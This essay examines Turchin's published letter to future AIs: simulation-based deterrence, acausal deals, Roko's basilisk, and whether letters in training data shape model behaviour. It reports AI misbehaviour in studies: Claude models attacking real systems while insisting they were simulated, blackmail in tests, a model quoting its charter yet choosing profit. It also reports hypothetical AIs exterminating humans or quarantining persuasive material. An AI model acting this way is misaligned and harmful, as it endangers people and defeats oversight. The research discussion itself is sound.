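If a maximizer values all planets equally, it loses one planet by sparing the Earth in reality and gains ten by sparing it in a simulation of this kind. It should spare the Earth if it thinks the probability of such a simulation is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If the probability were only Turchin's 0.5 per cent, the simulators would have to offer about 200 planets.

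That probability depends on how often civilizations like ours succeed in building a Friendly AI. Suppose one in a thousand succeeds and the other 999 lose control to a rogue AI. Each successful civilization must then offer more than 999 planets in total, for example by running a hundred simulations and rewarding the AI with ten planets in each. A civilization that owned many galaxies could easily give away that many planets.

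Soares thinks the odds may be far worse. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, he distinguishes a 20 per cent chance that humanity succeeds from success in 20 per cent of the parallel histories that branch off from the present under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. We can be unsure of an outcome that is the same in nearly all of them. If success required 75 quantum events to go humanity's way, each with even odds, humanity would succeed in only one history in 2^75, or about 4×10^22. Soares estimated that the survivors could then hardly obtain a single star for everyone else, even if they traded away all their matter.

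Matolcsi replies that we need not start counting from the present. Civilizations that resembled ours 200 years ago may have had much better chances, and they could run the simulations if they were similar enough to ours to have the same idea. A critic in the discussion answered that this helps little if the problem is too hard for any civilization like ours, since even histories that split from ours 12,000 years ago would then mostly fail. Nelson's 2012 list already included the possibility that humanity never had a significant chance of success. Nobody knows the true success rate, and a Young AI would act on its own estimate.

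Soares also doubted that the survivors could guess what the AIs in other histories wanted, since one might want paperclips and another gold obelisks. Simulations largely solve this problem because the survivors can let an AI arise in each one and reward it with whatever it turns out to value. Matolcsi admits, however, that some AIs may want things that nobody should give them.

The AI may also lose more than a planet by sparing humans, because keeping the Earth habitable might delay its first space probes. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three galaxies, about one five-billionth of the reachable universe, permanently out of reach. He would offer the AI a larger reward to make up for the loss.

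A kind civilization might not run such simulations at all, since a realistic copy of our world would contain much suffering. Matolcsi would prefer to fill the simulations with actors or imitation people who feel nothing. Failing that, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed. If an AI expected its simulators to have stricter ethical rules than Matolcsi's, it would have less reason to expect a test.

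*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes a more extreme deception, meant to survive Soares's objections. In this scenario, the simulators delete evidence of the outside world from mathematics and logic themselves, so an AI could not rule out a simulation by calculation. But if the AI distrusted its own reasoning that much, it would also have little reason to trust a calculation that favored sparing humans.

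### Would an AI act on the suspicion?

Nelson acknowledged in 2007 that neither he nor his readers would give in to hypothetical simulators, and asked only whether some AI might. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* he added that whatever leads people to ignore simulation arguments may apply to many or even all other powerful intelligences. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with this attitude would not manage to take over the world, but he concedes that some politically shrewd people would never take such an argument seriously. He also doubts that his offer would prevent killing during the takeover. An AI racing against rivals might use weapons of mass destruction, because it would value a better chance of winning the universe far more than ten planets.

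There is now some evidence of how AI systems behave when they say that they are in a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Turchin's argument requires doubt about reality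 to make an AI more careful, but here the belief in a simulation served as an excuse for recklessness. However, these models had instructions to break into a target and no reason to think that anyone was testing their benevolence. An AI that expected simulators to punish it for harming people, or to reward it for sparing them, might behave differently.

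## Can a letter published in advance strike a deal with an AI or change its behaviour?

When readers object that an AI could work out his arguments on its own, Turchin answers that the letter would save it time. In version 0.79, he adds that checking all his claims might take more computation than an AI could gain from human atoms, so it would do better to spare people first and check later. But an AI could save the same computation by ignoring the letter.

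Turchin gave a better answer in the LessWrong comments. An AI can work out game theory, but it cannot deduce what people have promised, so the letter informs it of three human commitments. People will install circuit breakers that react to an AI's first thought of betrayal, ask any future Friendly AI to carry out Nelson's deterrence, and keep their side of the AI Elf deal by helping to bring AI into existence.

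The circuit breakers show how such a commitment could work. Turchin argues that an AI can't search for a breaker without risking setting it off, so even an AI without one can't be sure it has none. He adds that people will keep some designs secret. He writes of "our commitment", but he doesn't run an AI laboratory and can't make promises for those who do. An AI would learn from the letter that one man proposed these commitments, but not whether anyone adopted them.

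### From Roko's basilisk to the AI Elf

The AI Elf is a reversal of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment named after the LessWrong user who posted it. In Roko's version, a future AI punishes everyone who could have helped create it but didn't, and people who foresee this help out of fear. The threat can only influence people who have heard of it, which is why some people tried to suppress the idea.

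Turchin thinks the basilisk doesn't work. Many people know about it, but it doesn't seem to motivate them, just as the certainty of death motivates few people to work on extending life. He also points out that modern economies run mostly on wages, because threats are a poor way to get people to carry out complex plans. Still, he finds something useful in the idea. The blackmail could work only if people were sure the AI would carry out the punishment, even though by then it would gain nothing by it. An AI that relied on it would therefore have to accept an obligation to act on a past bargain. Turchin wants to use the same kind of obligation to make it reward people.

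Turchin first suggests that the AI should reward those who helped. But if everyone received a million dollars and helpers received two million, the extra million would be a weak incentive. A much larger gap would in effect punish everybody else and bring back the basilisk. He settles on benevolence, with the same reward for all. This is fairer, but it gives individuals less reason to help, since those who do nothing are rewarded too. Turchin relies on people who already want a better future for everyone, and he says the hope that AI will solve our problems draws many people into the field.

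The deal has three sides:

- The AI will be benevolent, whatever its final goal, and will spend at least 0.001 of its resources on this, as payment for its existence.
- Humans will create a superintelligent AI as soon as possible, before some other catastrophe kills them. They will make it reasonably safe and will not impose constraints that damage its future development.
- Outside observers, such as aliens, the owners of a simulation or the AI's own successors, will join the pact and treat the AI's kindness to humans as evidence that they can trust it.

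The AI would give up a thousandth in this deal, which is a thousand times the millionth that Turchin requests elsewhere in the letter, and he doesn't explain the difference. By his figures, a millionth of a galaxy's energy is the energy of 100,000 stars, so a thousandth would be the energy of 100 million. The larger share also weakens his simulation argument, because a 0.5 per cent chance of being switched off is 5,000 times a millionth but only five times a thousandth.

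The human side of the deal is also a problem because it commits people to building the AI as soon as they can, while Turchin's own ranking of defences against dangerous AI begins with preventing or delaying its creation.

### Why would the AI pay?

Turchin compares the AI to the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker, who has no reason to pay his driver once he is in town. Most goals benefit from having an agent that pursues them, so the AI has already gained from being created by the time it decides whether to do anything for humanity in return.

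Turchin notes that an AI depends less on any particular group of people than the traveller does on the driver, because humanity will probably build some AI anyway. But he argues that another group would use different data and end up with an AI with a different goal. If he could choose between creating a paperclip maximizer and a "cartoonclipper", he could demand a bribe from the paperclip maximizer for creating it.

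But nobody is likely to make that choice, because people who build a paperclip maximizer will almost certainly do so by mistake. The driver leaves the traveller in the desert if she expects him to cheat, but the builders of a rogue AI either fail to predict its behaviour or predict it wrongly. The AI comes into existence whether or not it would keep its side of a deal, so it has no reason to think that its willingness to do so helped to create it.

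Slepnev made a similar objection in the email that Turchin reprints. He wrote that both parties have to verify an acausal deal before they accept it, but Turchin had agreed to cooperate with a future AI without verifying its benevolence, so the AI had no incentive to keep its side. Turchin answered that he was trying to sign "a deal with a devil", and that devils are known to forget their commitments. He conceded that the deal had little chance of working without a threat like Nelson's. But if the AI spares people because of the threat, it is unclear what the deal adds.

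Turchin has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on what the builders predicted. An AI that expects to create a successor will one day be in the driver's position, and will want the successor to repay its creator. He thinks the best way to pass on that disposition is to have it and show it. A LessWrong commenter likewise suggested that an AI should start cooperating early, because it might later be unable to change itself enough to convince others it was trustworthy. Turchin compared this to a reputation that begins at school. Both reasons concern the AI's future dealings, so they would apply even if humans had never offered it anything. But they are weaker for an AI that can reliably copy its own goals into its successor, or that doesn't expect to meet anyone it can't overpower.

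### A biased witness

Turchin also replied to the Effective Altruism Forum commenter who distrusted humans' arguments for their own survival. Turchin said that offers and questions are different from arguments. If he offers an AI ten paperclips in exchange for his life, his wish to live is evidence that he will keep his promise. The commenter answered that Turchin could still choose his questions to manipulate the AI and could be dishonest when making deals.

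Offers are indeed different, but they require more trust, because an AI can't check a promise the way it can check the mass of a planet. Turchin's wish to live explains why he would make the offer, but it gives him a reason to keep his promise only while the AI can kill him. Once he was safe, he would lose that reason, like the hitchhiker who has reached town.

Turchin's claims to special status make him harder to trust. He makes them so that a hacker can't use similar ones to control a Young AI. He asserts that at least one of six statements is true. Two of the six are that he is the only source of the consciousness that sustains the universe and that he knows how to create miracles. He also claims that he can give a benevolent AI infinite utility and any other AI infinite negative utility. He says he knows a further secret that the AI can learn only by scanning his brain, running a copy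 of it and asking him.

The first assertion is weaker than it looks, because one of the six statements is only that the message has a hidden part. If that is true, the other five can all be false. The claim about infinite rewards and punishments is harder to excuse. Turchin explains that he is making these claims before a hacker does, which gives an AI reason to think that he says things for their effect. That matters a great deal for his promises, though little for his calculations. Making the claims first doesn't offer much protection either, since a hacker could call Turchin phony, just as Turchin does all future "simulation prophets".

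In the humbler *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) acknowledges that humans will do almost anything to stay alive, that this may distort their philosophy, and that the letter itself may be an example. Chakrabarti asks the AI to point out any major errors that result.

### Letters as training data

In version 0.79, Turchin also writes that, besides sending an AI messages, people could "contaminate" its training data with the bias they want. Language models learn from huge collections of text, so a letter on the open web might both deliver a message and introduce that bias.

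Five years after Turchin posted the letter, a LessWrong commenter suggested that it might already be training data. The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, included texts from PhilPapers, the philosophy index that lists the letter. The commenter was referring to texts from before 2021, so the Pile could have contained at most an early version of the letter.

The comment included ChatGPT's response to a prompt that gave Turchin's name and the first words of the title. ChatGPT described an article called "Message to any future intelligence: How to be kind to the future", in which Turchin supposedly advised people to preserve knowledge, protect the diversity of life and think long-term. In the real letter, Turchin instead asks future AIs to be kind to people. ChatGPT could have produced the whole answer from the prompt alone, so the answer is not evidence that the model had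 learned any of Turchin's arguments.

Later writers had training data in mind from the start. A comment below the 2023 appeal to AI superintelligence, by James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller, invited readers to share copies to influence the training of future AIs. Chakrabarti reworked the appeal, hoping that the new version would enter training data and that people, and perhaps AIs, would keep improving it. This version covers enslavement and the destruction of ecosystems as well as killing, and in it Chakrabarti asks only that AIs wait, perhaps hundreds of years, before succeeding humans. Chakrabarti also takes a risk, in a text meant to make AIs safer, by inviting the AI to argue for and against "benevolent artificial anti-natalism", the idea that a kind AI might end human reproduction to prevent suffering.

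An argument can persuade an AI only if it withstands the AI's scrutiny, but the AI may need to read it only once. Training can change how a model tends to behave even if the text contains no good argument, but it usually takes many texts, and it happens before there is a Young AI to argue with. One commenter on the 2023 appeal thought it would be too late to present arguments to a fully formed superintelligence, but saw a small chance that such posts could affect how an AI turned out if they were in its training data.

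### What experiments on training data show

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves. They compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text without most of the material about AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the training data, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

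They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and two possible actions in each. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue many different goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered about two-thirds of the scenarios, and the researchers kept the rest aside to see whether the effects would carry over. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
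|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and some of it lasted after the researchers trained the models to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples then chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. The tests were simple multiple-choice questions, so they don't show what a capable AI would do with real power.

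These results support Turchin's worry that stories about hostile AIs might make AIs hostile. After its Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests, Anthropic similarly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

It doesn't follow that Turchin's letter would help. Tice and colleagues used about 2,800 documents for each scenario, whereas Turchin wrote one letter. Their documents showed AIs choosing the good action and explained why the AIs rejected the bad one. Turchin's letter contains no such example and discusses at length why an AI might want to kill people, so a model might learn from it that AIs are expected to want this.

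Turchin gives reasons for what he asks, which may be an advantage. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better worked well. Stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out its values, improved its behaviour even in very different situations. But almost all of Turchin's reasons appeal to the AI's self-interest, and a model that learned from them might be kind only when it expected to benefit.

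Later training can also undo these effects. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used a fictional job in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. They first trained the model on 190 million tokens, or fragments of text, about a charter that dispatchers should follow even when a cheaper crew is available. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced that figure to 13 per cent.

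In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained a different model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful choices. That model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then chose profit anyway. A paperclip maximizer might also be able to recite Turchin's letter without acting on it, since the training that gave it its goal could easily outweigh one text.

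None of this shows whether a Young AI would find the arguments convincing. If it could reread the letter and agree with it, it wouldn't need a trained habit of sparing humans. But it could also protect itself from persuasion. A Russian commenter whom Turchin quotes suggested that an AI could have an isolated copy of itself read new material first. If the material disrupted the AI's plans, the AI could delete the copy and ignore the material.

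### Turchin's 1 per cent, and the risks

Turchin estimates a chance of about 1 per cent that his message, or a more sophisticated one, will turn an unsafe AI into a safer one. In the summary, he makes a different claim, that publishing the letter increases humanity's chances of survival by roughly 1 per cent. If the chance of an unsafe AI were 50 per cent, a 1 per cent chance of making it safer would add only half a percentage point to our chances of survival. He doesn't show how he arrived at either figure. Since the first one includes better messages that may yet be written, the chance for this letter alone should be lower.

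He also says messages won't work on AIs that ignore speculative gambles, aren't intelligent enough, or have creators who tightly control their thinking. He expects messages to have little effect on AIs fighting each other for control of the world, although he hopes that two of them might cooperate if each knew the other had read about cooperative decision theory. Slepnev's objection applies here too, because an AI could know what its rival had read without knowing what the rival would do.

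Turchin admits that the letter probably has many flaws and might do harm. Thinking about simulations within simulations could lead an AI to serve imaginary creators or behave in completely unpredictable ways. A commenter on the 2023 appeal worried that telling an AI it might be in a simulation could encourage deception.

Another Russian commenter thought that an AI that believed the letter might exterminate humanity just to find out whether it was in a simulation. If nothing happened, it would know it was free to do as it liked, and it could recreate people later from stored DNA. Turchin replied that this knowledge wouldn't be worth the risk of being switched off or punished. That is a good answer for an AI that takes the risk seriously, but one that doubted the threat might think the experiment worthwhile.

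Turchin took these risks on everyone's behalf by publishing the letter. He acknowledges that this is an example of what Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them may take it even if the others think it unwise. He defends this by saying that he doesn't see anyone who could send a better message, and that he is willing to improve his own.
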